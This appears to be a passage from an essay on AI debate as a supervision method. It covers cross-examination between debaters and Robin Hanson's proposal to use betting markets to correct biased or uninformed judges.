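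The judge needs to read only the answers a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of her time. In theory, it also lets an error-free judge decide questions in NEXP instead of only those in PSPACE. NEXP includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

Cross-examination suits AI systems, which a designer can copy and restart from an earlier point. Human debaters need a substitute, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer differs from what the opponent expected. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures. AISI points out that more recent human experiments, such as the one by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, left it out, and asks whether anyone can replicate the benefit.

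Cross-examination helps a judge who lacks the knowledge to see through an ambiguous claim. It also counters evasive style more precisely than a word limit does, because the judge only has to notice that two answers conflict. But it doesn't change the incentives of a judge with a stake in the outcome, who can see the contradiction and still rule for the debater who made it.

### Betting on the answer

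Another possibility is to let anyone who thinks a judgement is wrong bet against it. Hanson proposed this for scientific disputes in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), because he thought academic institutions rewarded scientists for being popular and eloquent instead of right.

In his scheme, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim turns out to be true and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false, so the bank takes no risk. People then trade the coupons. If the first sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain $1.80 on each one they buy at that price, and their buying pushes it up.

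Betting can also pay for research. In one of Hanson's invented examples, a laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. The betting market gives a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain level, but the laboratory's result puts the chance at 0.1% or less. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells when the price has fallen to 0.7%, making $400,000.

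People with a stake in the answer can still try to distort such a market, but others can profit by betting against them. Hanson imagines a food company that wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It could buy coupons to keep the market's estimate of the danger low, but every purchase would offer a bargain to people who knew better, including its own employees. Hanson concedes that a market with few bettors is cheaper to move, and a company that stood to lose millions might willingly lose a few thousand dollars on bad bets.

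Some evidence suggests that bettors can predict scientific results. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project that tried to replicate 21 social-science studies published in *Nature* or *Science*. Before the replications, the researchers ran a betting market on them, and it predicted very well which studies would hold up. The replications then settled the bets, but most questions that need a debate have no comparable test.

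Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that only an experiment can reveal whether a hypothesis is true, and few bettors will have run one, so most add only their opinions. Hanson's laboratory shows how betting could encourage an experiment, but only if the market is large enough to cover the cost. In a smaller market, the price may still summarise what informed people already think, which could help a supervisor who knows less than they do.

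Hanson would have a judging organisation decide the winner on an agreed date, paid from a share of the money in the market. A market too small to cover the judges' fee could use a lottery to pay for careful judging. Suppose a market contains $10, the judges may take at most 10%, and they charge $5. The organisers gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 covers the fee and the judges rule. If they lose, every coupon becomes worthless, so nobody needs a ruling.

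Hanson would keep these judges honest by making them hold bets that a later, more expensive panel will uphold their verdict. He also suggests choosing jurors at random from people who have never had a stake in the question, and letting them rule that the claim is too vague to judge. He admits that questions taking decades to settle would attract less careful betting, because investors could earn more elsewhere. Even a few months would usually be too long to wait when training an AI system.

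If the answer to a question will eventually become clear, betting can counter several failures at once. It gives people a reason to find missing facts, and anyone who doesn't share a judge's systematic error, taste for rhetoric or stake in the answer can profit by correcting the price. Hanson acknowledges that betting may never settle moral and religious questions, but replies that every incentive system needs some arbiter and that questions that are hard to bet on are hard for other systems too.

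That reply is fair, but the bettors still depend on the arbiter. Suppose the evidence favours B, but the final panel has an 80% chance of ruling for A because its members find A more comfortable. A bettor who knows this should still be willing to pay up to $8 for a coupon that pays $10 if the panel rules for A.
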